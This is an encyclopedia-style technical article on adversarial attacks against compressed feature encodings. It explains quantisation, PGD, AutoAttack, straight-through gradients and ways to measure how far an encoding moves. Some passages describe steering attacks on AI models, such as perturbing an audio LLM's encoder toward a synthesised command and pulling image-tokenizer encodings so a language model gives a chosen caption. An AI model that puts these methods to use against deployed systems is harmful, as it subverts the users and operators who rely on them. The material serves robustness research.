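# Adversarial attacks on compressed feature encodings

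## Encoders, compressed features and adversarial examples

An adversarial attack on a compressed feature encoding is a small, deliberate change to an input, such as an image, that shifts the short internal representation a machine-learning system computes from it. Many systems first reduce the input to a much shorter list of numbers or string of codes, then make a decision from that alone, so they can't check a distorted encoding against the original input. The subject is part of adversarial robustness, the study of inputs deliberately altered to make a model fail. It also draws on data compression, because the way a system compresses its input affects what an attacker can change in the encoding.

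An encoder E maps an input x to an encoding z = E(x), which may be one vector, a set of vectors or a string of codes. A head h maps z to a prediction, so the whole system computes h(E(x)). In classification, the head gives each class a score, and the prediction is the class with the highest score. A neural network is a chain of layers, each working on the output of the one before, so any network can be split into a front part, E, and the rest, h. The interesting places to split are where the data has become small. Engineers often put a narrow layer, called a bottleneck, at such a point so that z takes few bits to send or store.

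### Where compressed encodings occur

The simplest example is the autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder compresses the input into z, the decoder reconstructs the input from z, and training reduces the difference between the input and its reconstruction. This needs no labels, and a classifier head can later use z without the decoder. In *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017) compressed 128×128-pixel colour images into 32×32 grids of 9-bit codes. The codes used nearly 43 times fewer bits than the raw pixels, and the reconstructed images looked only slightly blurrier. With speech, their model kept the words of a recording but changed the intonation. Training determines which information this kind of encoder keeps.

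In split computing, a phone, drone or sensor runs E and sends z over the network to a server, which runs h. Splitting an ordinary neural network does not by itself reduce the data sent. Pang, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Large Model Feature Coding* that the features can be larger than the raw input. For one large vision model in their benchmark, the features of a single image are 1,029 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. Furtuanpey, Raith and Dustdar (2023) found in *FrankenSplit* that the widely used ResNet image classifiers have no early narrow point, so an engineer has to insert one. Matsubara, Yang and colleagues (2021) did so in *Supervised Compression for Resource-Constrained Edge Computing Systems* by training a small encoder for the device whose output, once decoded on the server, imitates the features of a large "teacher" network. They then froze that encoder and fitted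 separate server-side parts for classification, object detection and segmentation (marking which pixels belong to which object).

The same arrangement occurs inside a single data centre. Pang and colleagues describe an operator that runs a large encoder once over a collection of images, stores the compressed features and later trains lightweight heads on them. The video standards body MPEG is working on a standard for coding intermediate features, and according to *Visual Token Codec* (2026), its test protocol measures bitrate and task accuracy together.

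A learned codec is an image format whose compression step is a neural network. *End-to-End Learned Image Coding* (Lu, Shi and Ma, 2026) describes the usual layout, in which one network maps the picture to a grid of numbers, a quantiser makes the numbers discrete, an entropy coder writes them as a bitstream, and a second network rebuilds the picture. Training minimises R + λD, where R is the expected number of bits, D is the difference between the original and the rebuilt picture, and λ sets how many bits an improvement in quality is worth. JPEG AI, an international standard of this type, also provides for classifying an image directly from its compressed representation.

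Language models work on sequences of discrete symbols, so an image tokenizer has to convert a picture into such a sequence before a model can predict it in the same way as text. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares tokenizers that turn a 256×256 image into a 16×16 grid of tokens, each an index into a vocabulary of up to 16,384 entries. The researchers added those entries to the vocabulary of an existing language model. At 14 bits per token, the image takes up 3,584 bits, compared with about 1.57 million for the raw pixels.

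Most vision-language models still take continuous vectors from an image encoder (OneRec Team, *Kelix Technical Report*, 2026). In these models, a "token" is one vector in the image sequence. According to the survey *Compression Tells Intelligence* (2026), it is mainly models that handle images and text as one kind of sequence that use discrete image tokens.

### Quantisation and entropy coding

Quantisation replaces a continuous value with the nearest entry of a fixed set. The simplest version rounds each number to the nearest integer, as the split system of Matsubara and colleagues does. Vector quantisation treats several numbers at once. The system keeps a codebook of K vectors e₁, e₂ and so on, which it learns during training. For each vector zᵢ in the encoding it finds the nearest entry and stores only the index of that entry:

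qᵢ = argminₖ ‖zᵢ − eₖ‖₂

The receiver holds the same codebook and looks up the entry. We write z for the encoder's output before quantisation and Q(z) for the quantised version where the two need to be distinguished, so the system computes h(Q(E(x))).

A codebook divides the space of encodings into cells, one for each entry, and every encoding in a cell is replaced by the same entry. With a codebook of two entries, 0 and 1, the values 0.05 and 0.45 both become 0 although they are 0.4 apart, while 0.49 and 0.51 become 0 and 1. A shift in the encoding therefore changes the token only if it crosses into another cell. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues, 2026) notes that a small shift is enough near a cell boundary.

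Entropy coding then gives likely codes short bit strings and unlikely codes long ones. Ideally, a code that occurs half the time takes one bit, and a code that occurs once in 1,024 times takes ten. The sender and receiver share the probabilities, and the step is lossless, so it changes the length of the message but not the head's input. Furtuanpey and colleagues therefore measure the size of transmitted features by their entropy, roughly how unpredictable they are, rather than by how many numbers they contain.

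### Adversarial examples, budgets and access

The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which reported that imperceptible changes to a test image could change a network's prediction. An adversarial example is an input x + δ that lies close to a correctly classified x and receives a wrong label. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the stock illustration of two panda pictures that look the same to a person, only one of which the network labels correctly. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017) calls an attack targeted if it aims at one particular wrong label and non-targeted if any wrong label will do.

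A norm of δ measures how close the altered image is to the original. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The perturbation budget ε is the largest value the chosen norm may take, so ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. Digital images commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale these values to run from 0 to 1, so an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel by up to four levels. Such changes are hard to see but leave the attacker a great deal of freedom. A 256×256 colour image has 196,608 colour values, and changing all of them by the full amount gives δ an ℓ2 norm of about 7. Interpreting a budget therefore requires knowing both the norm and the image size.

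Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the resulting labels or scores. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* also found that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another with different layers or different training data, so a black-box attacker can build an example on a substitute model and hope it transfers to the target.

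Two-stage systems allow an intermediate case, in which the attacker has the encoder but not the head. This case is realistic because, as Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe, developers plug pre-trained image tokenizers into many larger systems. In the multimodal models they consider, the language model has ten to a hundred times as many parameters as the tokenizer. An attacker who can obtain and run the tokenizer may not have access to the rest of the system, or may not want to pay to run it.

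### Projected gradient descent, APGD and AutoAttack

Most white-box attacks are a search for the δ that raises some quantity L as far as the budget allows. To cause a wrong label, the usual choice of L is the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. Training lowers this loss by adjusting the weights. The attacker leaves the weights alone and raises it by adjusting the input. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the standard method, goes as follows for an ℓ∞ budget:

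1. Start at x, or at a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient of L with respect to the input, which gives for every pixel value the direction in which a small change would raise L.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Bring any value that has strayed more than ε from its original back to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1. Return to step 2 until the iterations run out.

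With P for the correction in step 4, one round is xₜ₊₁ = P(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ))). Suppose ε is 4/255, α is 1/255 and the search starts at x. A pixel value whose gradient keeps its sign reaches the limit after four rounds and stays there. If the sign flips before then, the value moves in the opposite direction. For an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient instead of just its sign, and the correction shortens δ to length ε. L need not involve labels, so an attacker can use the distance between two encodings as L to search for inputs that change the encoding.

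PGD builds on the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size ε. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced that method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and attributed neural networks' vulnerability to their largely linear behaviour. If a score is a weighted sum of the inputs, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which can be large when there are many thousands of inputs. Real networks are not fully linear, so many small steps usually work better than one. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but acknowledged that isolated points with higher loss might exist.

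Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced some of PGD's failures to its fixed step size. Their variant, Auto-PGD (APGD), starts with a step of 2ε. At set checkpoints, it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the moves since the last checkpoint raised L, or if the best value of L has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best point so far. Each move also includes part of the previous one. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

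The choice of loss can also weaken an attack. When a model is extremely confident, the cross-entropy gradient shrinks to almost nothing and the attack stalls. Croce and Hein therefore added a second loss, based on differences between class scores and unaffected by their overall scale. On one model with 81.3% accuracy on clean images, APGD with cross-entropy reduced accuracy only to 79.7%, while a targeted version with the new loss reduced it to 41.2%.

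AutoAttack combines both versions of APGD with two older attacks: FAB, which looks for the smallest δ that changes the label, and Square Attack, a black-box random search. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under all four attacks at the stated budget. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models, with ℓ∞ budgets such as 8/255 for the small images of CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for the larger ones of ImageNet. In all but one case they got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.0% to 44.0%, while one defence for handwritten digits fell from 64.3% to zero. A robust accuracy measured by attack is thus an upper limit, and how close it is to the true value depends on the attack used.

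### Getting a gradient past a quantiser

The chain rule gives the gradient in step 2 as the product of the derivatives of all the layers between the loss and the input. A quantiser's output is constant inside each cell, so its derivative there is zero. At a boundary between cells, the output jumps and has no derivative. If everything the head receives has passed through the quantiser, the gradient at the input is also zero, and the attack makes no progress even if the model is fragile.

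The same obstacle stops an encoder from learning, and the remedy, the straight-through estimator, came from encoder training. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits it to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The forward pass applies the real quantiser, while the backward pass treats the quantiser as the identity function, so the gradient passes through unchanged. Van den Oord and colleagues trained their autoencoder this way, copying the gradient from the decoder's input to the encoder's output. The resulting gradient estimate is biased but usable as long as Q(z) stays near z. Codec designers often train with random noise instead. Matsubara and colleagues, for example, add noise between −½ and ½ to imitate rounding. Their finished system still rounds, so an attacker has to deal with the real quantiser.

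Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used the straight-through estimator to attack defences and generalised it so that any smooth approximation could replace a non-differentiable layer on the backward pass. The forward pass must still use the original layer. When they used the approximation in both directions, the attack became many times weaker or failed completely. Even with an exact forward pass, the attack often needs more iterations because the approximation makes each step slightly inaccurate. Of nine defences from a 2018 conference, seven seemed strong because their gradients were missing or misleading, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and the seventh partly. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also use the straight-through estimator when they run AutoAttack on classifiers built on image tokenizers.

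A quantised system may score well under attack because it is robust or because the attacker's gradient was useless. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists quantisation among the steps that make the second explanation much more likely. Athalye and colleagues describe some signs that the gradient may be useless. A one-step attack may beat an iterative one, a black-box attack may beat a white-box one, or the success rate may not rise with the budget, even though an attacker with no limit on δ should succeed on every input.

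## What makes an attack an attack on the encoding

Researchers use "latent-space attack" and similar names for at least three different things. In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer, 2026), the attacker makes a small change to an image that moves its encoding as far as possible. In *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing* (Zhang, Abdi and colleagues, 2023), the attacker changes the encoding itself while it travels from a device to a server. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) searches for an encoding that decodes into a misleading image, then submits that image to classifiers that work on pixels.

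These cases differ in whether the attacker changes the input or the encoding, and in whether the attacker's objective, the quantity that the search tries to raise or lower, measures the encoding or the prediction. An end-to-end attack, such as that of Shaar and colleagues, changes the input, and its objective measures the prediction. An encoding attack, such as that of Demchenko and colleagues, also changes the input, but its objective measures the encoding. A latent perturbation, the kind that Zhang and colleagues study, changes the encoding, and its objective measures the prediction. Changing the encoding with an objective that also measures the encoding needs no search, because an attacker who can write to the encoding can move it directly as far as the budget allows.

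### The three objectives

Let ℓ be the cross-entropy loss and y the correct label. In their untargeted forms, the objectives are:

- End-to-end attack: maximise ℓ(h(E(x + δ)), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
- Encoding attack: maximise d(E(x + δ), E(x)) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε
- Latent perturbation: maximise ℓ(h(E(x) + η), y) subject to ‖η‖ ≤ σ

Here d is a distance between encodings, η is the change to the encoding, and σ is the budget for that change. To target a label, the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead of raising the loss for the correct one (*Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, 2026). A white-box attack requires the following:

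| | End-to-end attack | Encoding attack | Latent perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | Input | Input | Encoding |
| What the objective measures | Prediction | Encoding | Prediction |
| Label | Correct or target label | None | Correct or target label |
| Gradients | Head and encoder | Encoder | Head |
| Access | Input | Input | Channel or storage that holds the encoding |

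An attacker who has the head can get around the need for a label by running the system on the clean input and using its answer as the label. Access to the head matters more, because in stored-feature systems like the one Pang and colleagues describe, an attacker can prepare an encoding attack before any head exists. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attack a tokenizer without even needing the codebook, because they measure the encoding before quantisation.

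A latent perturbation requires no knowledge of the encoder, but the attacker has to get between the encoder and the head. Zhang and colleagues assume a man-in-the-middle who intercepts the transmission and alters it without detection. They also point out that the values in an encoding, unlike pixel values, depend on the model and have no fixed limits except those of the number format. This makes σ hard to interpret. If an engineer multiplies every encoding by ten and has the head divide by ten, the system behaves exactly as before, but the same σ allows a tenth of the effect.

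Every change δ to the input changes the encoding by some η = E(x + δ) − E(x), and an attacker on the channel with a large enough σ could produce the same η directly. A system that keeps its answer under every latent perturbation up to σ therefore also withstands every input attack that displaces the encoding by no more than σ in the same norm. But for many values of η, no small change to the input leads to E(x) + η, so a successful latent perturbation does not show that a small change to the input would have worked.

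### Pushing an encoding away and pulling it towards a target

The encoding attack above is untargeted, meaning that it pushes z as far as possible from its clean value in any direction. Demchenko and colleagues use the Euclidean distance ‖E(x) − E(x + δ)‖₂ for d, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues sum the squared distances over all the vectors in the encoding. At the clean image, the two encodings are identical, so the distance is at its minimum and the gradient gives no direction to follow. Demchenko and colleagues therefore start the search from a random point within the budget.

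The untargeted form also needs a firm limit on δ, not just a penalty on its size. Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) tried it with a penalty in *Adversarial Examples for Generative Models*, and the search usually failed to produce a reasonable adversarial example. They attributed this to the loss being unbounded, since the distance can always grow. A large gain in distance could therefore outweigh the penalty for a large change to the image.

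In the targeted form, the attacker picks a guide input x_g and pulls the encoding towards the guide's:

minimise d(E(x + δ), E(x_g)) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This formula contains no label, but the attacker can use knowledge of the classes to choose the guide. Bhagwatkar and colleagues, for instance, choose an image that fits the caption they want a language model to produce. The method also works for sound. In *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* (2025), the attackers synthesise a spoken command, compute its encoding, and look for a single perturbation that moves the encodings of most recordings towards that of the command. They compute gradients through the encoder only.

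The targeted form has a definite end point, which is an exact match between the two encodings. The head's only input is z, so once they match, any deterministic head gives the same answer for the attacked input as for the guide. The attacker can work towards that result without knowing the head. The untargeted form has no such guarantee, since a large displacement of the encoding may not change the answer.

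### Matching a hidden layer

The targeted form came first. In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (2015), Sabour, Cao and colleagues took a source image and a guide image and searched for an image close to the source whose activations at a chosen layer matched the guide's. They minimised the squared Euclidean distance between the two images' activations at that layer and usually let each pixel value change by at most 10 levels out of 255.

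In one test, Sabour and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of source and guide images from ImageNet and used layer FC7, near the end of an image classifier called CaffeNet. The classifier never gave the altered image the source's label, and in 95% of cases it gave the guide's. On other networks the share was 97% to 100%. The search for the altered images used no labels. Networks other than the one attacked misclassified 54% of the altered images on average, though usually not as the guide's class.

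They also measured how far the altered image's encoding remained from the guide's, as a fraction of the original distance between source and guide. At FC7 the mean fraction was 0.32 with a limit of 5 levels and 0.12 with a limit of 10. So the encoding moved most of the way to an unrelated picture's encoding while the image looked unchanged.

A label attack changes only as much of the encoding as the wrong label requires, which is less than an attack on the encoding itself changes. Sabour and colleagues compared which units at each layer had non-zero output for the altered image and for its source. At FC7, the overlap was 12% after their attack on the encoding and 39% after a label attack. At the first convolutional layer, it was 78% and 94%. The encodings from their attack also lay among those of natural images near the guide, while those from the label attack fitted poorly among their nearest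 neighbours.

Sabour and colleagues then replaced the trained weights with random ones, and the attack still worked. With orthonormal random weights, the remaining fraction at FC7 was again 0.12 at 10 levels. An encoding can therefore be easy to move without training, and the architecture may account for much of the effect. They also tested whether the near-linearity of networks, which Goodfellow and colleagues had used to explain ordinary adversarial examples, could explain this attack. An attack computed on a linear approximation of the network left at least 80% of the distance to the guide, whereas the full attack could reduce it to 50% or less even at the second convolutional layer. The attack sometimes failed on low-resolution images and handwritten characters because it needed such a large limit that traces of the guide became visible.

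### Attacking autoencoders

Tabacof, Tavares and Valle (2016), in *Adversarial Images for Variational Autoencoders*, wanted an autoencoder to take in one picture and reconstruct another. They first tried to pull the decoder's output towards the target picture, but this only blurred the reconstruction. They then attacked the encoding, the narrowest point in the network, by searching for a change δ to the input x that minimised d(E(x + δ), E(x_g)) + C‖δ‖, where E is the encoder, x_g is the target picture and C sets how heavily the search penalises larger changes. For ordinary autoencoders, d was the Euclidean distance. A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes an input as a probability distribution, so for VAEs d was the KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ.

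The experiment used 25 random image pairs, with 100 values of C for each, from handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of house numbers (SVHN). The encodings were 20 and 100 numbers long. The reconstruction moved toward the target roughly in proportion to the size of the change to the input, until the two encodings were essentially the same. Changes as small as those that fool a classifier barely altered the reconstruction.

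Tabacof and colleagues concluded that autoencoders are much more robust than classifiers, but their experiment is better evidence of how demanding the attack's goal was than of any special protection in the encoding. An attack on a classifier succeeds as soon as another class scores higher than the correct one, while their attack on the autoencoder had to replace an entire picture. Their measurements support this reading, because the classifiers' scores also changed in proportion to the change in the input, and the sudden jump appeared only after those scores were converted to probabilities.

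Kos and colleagues compared three attacks on the same autoencoders. In their scenario, a sender and a receiver share an autoencoder to save bandwidth, and an attacker has a copy of it. The attacker gives the sender a harmless-looking picture, and the receiver decodes something else. The classifier attack trains a classifier on the encodings and then runs an ordinary targeted attack against it. The VAE-loss attack compares the decoder's output with the reconstruction of a target picture. The latent attack minimises the Euclidean distance between the input's encoding and a target encoding. Only the latent attack is an encoding attack. The other two are end-to-end attacks, one on the classifier that the attacker built and one on the decoder.

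On MNIST, the classifier attack cut the attached classifier's accuracy from 98.05% to 2% or less for every target digit. Yet when the target was a 4, none of the reconstructions was classified as a 4 after being fed back through the encoder and classifier. An attack can thus fool one head without having the same effect on another use of the encoding, such as reconstruction.

The latent and VAE-loss attacks did about equally well on MNIST. On SVHN, with zero as the target digit, the latent attack produced about 85 convincing zeros out of 100 and the VAE-loss attack about five. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, the VAE-loss attack gave the better reconstructions. The VAE-loss attack was slower because it runs the decoder at every step. It took 895 seconds for 1,000 SVHN examples, compared with 242 for the latent attack.

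The SVHN result is weakened because Kos and colleagues used penalties instead of a common budget, and the latent attack changed the images more, with a mean ℓ2 norm of 2.80 against 2.36. Of the 12 examples they show, two already look like zeros to a person and two more can be read either way. The difference in norm seems too small to explain the gap between 85 and five, but some of those successes came from pictures that had visibly changed.

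Gondim-Ribeiro, Tabacof and Valle (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Variational Autoencoders*, made a more systematic comparison on the same three datasets. For 20 image pairs per dataset and 51 penalty settings per pair, they plotted how close the reconstruction came to the target against how much the input had changed. They measured resistance by the area under the curve, on a scale of 0 to 100, with higher values meaning a more resistant model.

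Against a plain VAE, the attack on the encoding was slightly stronger than the attack on the output, with areas of 25 and 27 (a smaller area means a stronger attack). Against a convolutional VAE, the areas were 27 and 33. The output attack was stronger against a 16-step version of DRAW, an autoencoder that builds up its picture over several steps and attends to one part of the image at a time. The area was 95 under the encoding attack and 47 under the output attack. With a single step, the encoding attack was again stronger, at 33 against 37, so the reversal depended on the number of steps. Testing the 16-step model with the encoding attack alone would have made it look nearly immune. None of the attacks reproduced the target well without visibly distorting the input.

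### Logits, ordinary hidden layers and style changes

Logits are the scores, one per class, that a classifier computes just before it turns them into probabilities. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) groups attacks on logits with attacks on the output and treats the method of Sabour and colleagues separately, because it works on intermediate layers. This division is usually right, because an attacker who changes the logits is directly changing the prediction.

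*Adversarial Robustness* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2017) describes end-to-end attacks that are hard to distinguish from targeted encoding attacks, because they move the logits towards a chosen vector by Euclidean distance. The vector either had the value 100 for the desired class and −100 for every other class, or was the average of the logits of correctly classified training images from the desired class. Both attacks are end-to-end because Rozsa et al. chose the vector by class and stopped the search once the system gave the desired label.

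The logits can still be an encoding in another system. Rozsa and colleagues also attacked Openmax, a head that replaces the last step of a classifier. It takes the logits as features, compares them with the average for each class, and may answer "unknown". In a test with a dozen images, Openmax was harder to fool than the ordinary last step when the attackers aimed at the vector of 100s and −100s, but equally vulnerable when they aimed at the class averages. An attacker who pulled the logits towards those of a guide image, without using Openmax, would be attacking the encoding. Sabour and colleagues found that earlier layers can be harder to attack than the logits. On a classifier retrained to recognise photographic styles, they could readily produce adversarial images at the class scores, but at FC7 the search often stopped far from the guide.

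An attack on a hidden layer of an uncompressed network has the same form as an encoding attack, but the layer may not compress its input. CaffeNet takes in 154,587 values. Its second convolutional layer outputs 186,624, a fifth more than the input, while FC7 outputs 4,096. With a limit of 10 levels, the attack left 0.66 of the distance at the convolutional layer and 0.12 at FC7. Layer size does not explain this difference, since the attack also left 0.66 at a neighbouring layer with 43,264 values, and Sabour and colleagues found no simple relation between a layer's size and how closely the attack could match it. FC7 is deeper as well as smaller, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of depth and size.

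Other researchers attacked hidden layers for reasons unrelated to compression. Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples*, moved the features at one layer of an ordinary classifier towards a target so that their examples would also fool networks they could not inspect. *FDA* (2019) describes an attack that disrupts the features at every layer, because attacks on the output scores often only change the prediction to a similar class or leave the original class fairly probable. It is not an attack on one encoding, since it covers layers on both sides of any split between encoder and head. Such work shows how to write and optimise the objective, but it is weak evidence about bottlenecks because these networks were not built to make z small.

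*Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, 2020) changes features directly. The attack passes an image through an encoder, made of the first layers of a trained network, and adjusts the mean and variance of each channel (one of the grids of numbers that make up the features). Xu and colleagues take these statistics to represent style, such as vivid or pale colours. A decoder turns the adjusted features into a new image, and the search keeps adjusting them until a classifier mislabels that image. This is an end-to-end attack because the classifier receives an ordinary image and the objective depends on the classifier's prediction, but the limit on changes applies to the style features instead of the pixels. Xu and colleagues note that an ordinary pixel attack is the special case in which the encoder and decoder leave the image unchanged.

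The style attack's unusual budget makes its results hard to compare with others. On a CIFAR-10 model trained by the method of Mądry and colleagues, accuracy was 41.43% under PGD and 7.05% under the style attack. The style attack changed the pixels far more than PGD did, but people judging which image looked more realistic still chose the altered image over the original 41.9% of the time. The two attacks moved the image about equally far in feature space. The distance moved therefore cannot identify an encoding attack, since an end-to-end attack may move the features just as far while causing a wrong label.

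The attack by Shaar and colleagues belongs in the same category. They adjust the encoding of an image generator's autoencoder, but the loss is the cross-entropy of a substitute classifier, and a penalty discourages pixel changes of more than 16/255. With one substitute, their images fooled nine classifiers 89.9% of the time on average, compared with 83.4% for the best earlier method. The autoencoder belongs to the attacker and none of the nine classifiers uses it, so these figures measure how well the altered images transfer between classifiers, not how robust an encoder is.

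## Measuring how far a continuous encoding has moved

The objective of an encoding attack includes a distance d between two encodings, and reporting the attack's strength also requires choosing a distance. The usual choices are Euclidean distance, cosine distance and, for encoders that output probability distributions, KL divergence. These can give completely different results for the same attack. All three need continuous values, so in a quantised system they apply before quantisation. After quantisation, researchers can measure the token flip rate, which is the share of tokens that changed.

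### Euclidean and cosine distance

Let z be the clean encoding and z′ the attacked one. The Euclidean distance, or ℓ2 distance, between them is ‖z′ − z‖₂.

Cosine distance compares only their directions:

1 − (z · z′) / (‖z‖₂ ‖z′‖₂)

The fraction is the cosine similarity. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite vectors, so cosine distance runs from 0 to 2.

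ℓ2 distance and cosine distance can rank two moves in opposite orders. Suppose an attack moves an encoding from (3, 4) to (6, 8). The ℓ2 distance is √(3² + 4²) = 5, the length of the original encoding. The cosine similarity is (18 + 32) / (5 × 10) = 1, so the cosine distance is 0. Moving the same encoding to (4, 3) instead gives a smaller ℓ2 distance of 1.41 but a larger cosine distance of 0.04.

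Cosine distance does not depend on an encoding's length, which is harmless if the head's output does not depend on it either. This is the case when CLIP, a widely used pair of encoders for images and text, classifies an image. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) describes the predicted class as the one whose text encoding has the highest cosine similarity to the image encoding. Doubling the image encoding therefore leaves the prediction unchanged, although the ℓ2 distance is large. The output of a decoder that rebuilds a picture from the same encoding might change greatly. Neither distance accounts for which coordinates the head relies on, so a shift that has no effect on the head's output can count as much as one that changes the answer.

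If the system scales every encoding to length 1, the squared ℓ2 distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, so the choice between them hardly matters. PGD with an ℓ∞ budget uses only the sign of the gradient, so it would take the same steps with either. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) uses cosine distance to attack normalised CLIP encodings without labels, and *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) also tests a CLIP defence against a label-free attack based on cosine similarity.

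### KL divergence between Gaussian encodings

A variational autoencoder gives each coordinate of the encoding a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder receives a random draw from that bell curve. The KL divergence of a distribution p from a distribution q is the average of ln(p/q) over values drawn from p. Take one coordinate, with mean μ for the clean input and μ′ for the attacked one, and the same σ for both. For a value t,

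ln(p(t)/q(t)) = [(t − μ′)² − (t − μ)²] / (2σ²)

Values drawn from p have an average squared distance of σ² from μ and of σ² + (μ′ − μ)² from μ′. Subtracting one from the other leaves (μ′ − μ)² / (2σ²). If the coordinates are independent, as in the usual "diagonal" encoding, their contributions add up:

KL = ½ Σᵢ (μ′ᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ²

A shift of 1 in one mean adds 0.5 nats to the KL divergence at σ = 1 and 50 nats at σ = 0.1 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The two bell curves overlap heavily at σ = 1, so the decoder would often receive similar values from either, but at σ = 0.1 they are ten standard deviations apart. When every σ is 1, KL divergence is half the squared ℓ2 distance between the means.

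If the attack also changes the spread, the KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. With equal means, the divergence of a Gaussian with σ = 1 from one with σ = 0.1 is 47.2 nats, while the reverse is 1.8. KL divergence also does not reflect how the head uses the encoding. For a classifier that uses only the means, the shift would be 1 in both cases above.

In their attack on variational autoencoders, Tabacof and colleagues found that KL divergence worked better than ℓ2 distance.

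### Scale, dimension and centring

Rescaling an encoder's outputs changes every ℓ2 displacement, just as it changes the meaning of the budget σ for a latent perturbation. The ℓ2 distance also depends on the number of coordinates. If an attack shifts every coordinate by 0.1, the distance is 1.96 with 384 coordinates and 3.92 with 1,536. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) reports that attacks on CLIP's text encoders produced a larger loss in larger models, both before and after adversarial training. Without a common scale, such a result could mean that the larger models are more fragile or just that their outputs are bigger.

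The usual remedy is to divide the displacement by the average distance between the clean encodings of different inputs. This cancels the scale of the outputs and, if the coordinates vary by similar amounts, largely cancels the effect of how many there are. A value of 1 means that the attack moved the encoding as far as the encodings of two unrelated inputs typically lie apart.

Dividing by an average distance does not help when some coordinates vary much more than others. Suppose one coordinate varies by several hundred between images, another varies by about 1, and the head uses only the second. An attack can then replace everything the head uses while moving the encoding by less than 1% of the average distance.

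Cosine distance needs no correction for scale, but it depends on where the origin lies. The encodings (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), makes them point in opposite directions, with a similarity of −1. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) subtract the mean encoding of a set of training images before computing cosine similarity, because they found that the outputs of several popular image encoders lie well away from the origin.

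Centring made the attack slightly stronger on all four encoders tested. It had the largest effect on MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images, lowering accuracy under attack from 9.2% to 6.2%. For the other three, the difference was half a percentage point or less. The attack was already strong without centring, so centring matters more for interpreting a reported similarity than for breaking these encoders.

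### Comparing the displacement with other inputs

Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, proposed a set of measures that need neither labels nor a head. Two of them express displacement relative to the distances between clean encodings. For an untargeted attack that turns x into x̂, the universal quantile is

q = P[d(E(x′), E(x″)) ≤ d(E(x̂), E(x))]

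where x′ and x″ are random inputs. A value of 0.9 means that the attack moved the encoding at least as far as the distance between 90% of random pairs. For an attack that pulls x towards a target x_t, the relative quantile is

r = d(E(x̂), E(x_t)) / d(E(x), E(x_t))

This is the fraction of the original distance that remains, the same quantity that Sabour and colleagues reported for their attacks on hidden layers.

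Both measures treat crowded and sparse regions of the encoding space alike, although a small move in a crowded region can carry an encoding past many others. The breakaway risk takes this into account. It is the probability that the attacked encoding lies nearer to another input's encoding than to its own:

P[d(E(x̂), E(x′)) < d(E(x̂), E(x))]

Here x̂ is the input within the budget whose encoding is farthest from E(x). Suppose the encodings lie on a line, with the clean encoding at 0, the attacked encoding at 6, and the encodings of two other inputs at 10 and −10. The attacked encoding is 6 from its clean position, 4 from the encoding at 10 and 16 from the one at −10, so it has broken away with respect to only the input encoded at 10. A related measure, nearest-neighbour accuracy, is the share of attacked inputs whose nearest clean encoding is still their own.

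The overlap risk concerns pairs of inputs that an attacker pushes towards each other. Let a(x, x′) be the input within the budget around x whose encoding comes closest to E(x′). The risk is

P[d(E(x), E(a(x′, x))) < d(E(x), E(a(x, x′)))]

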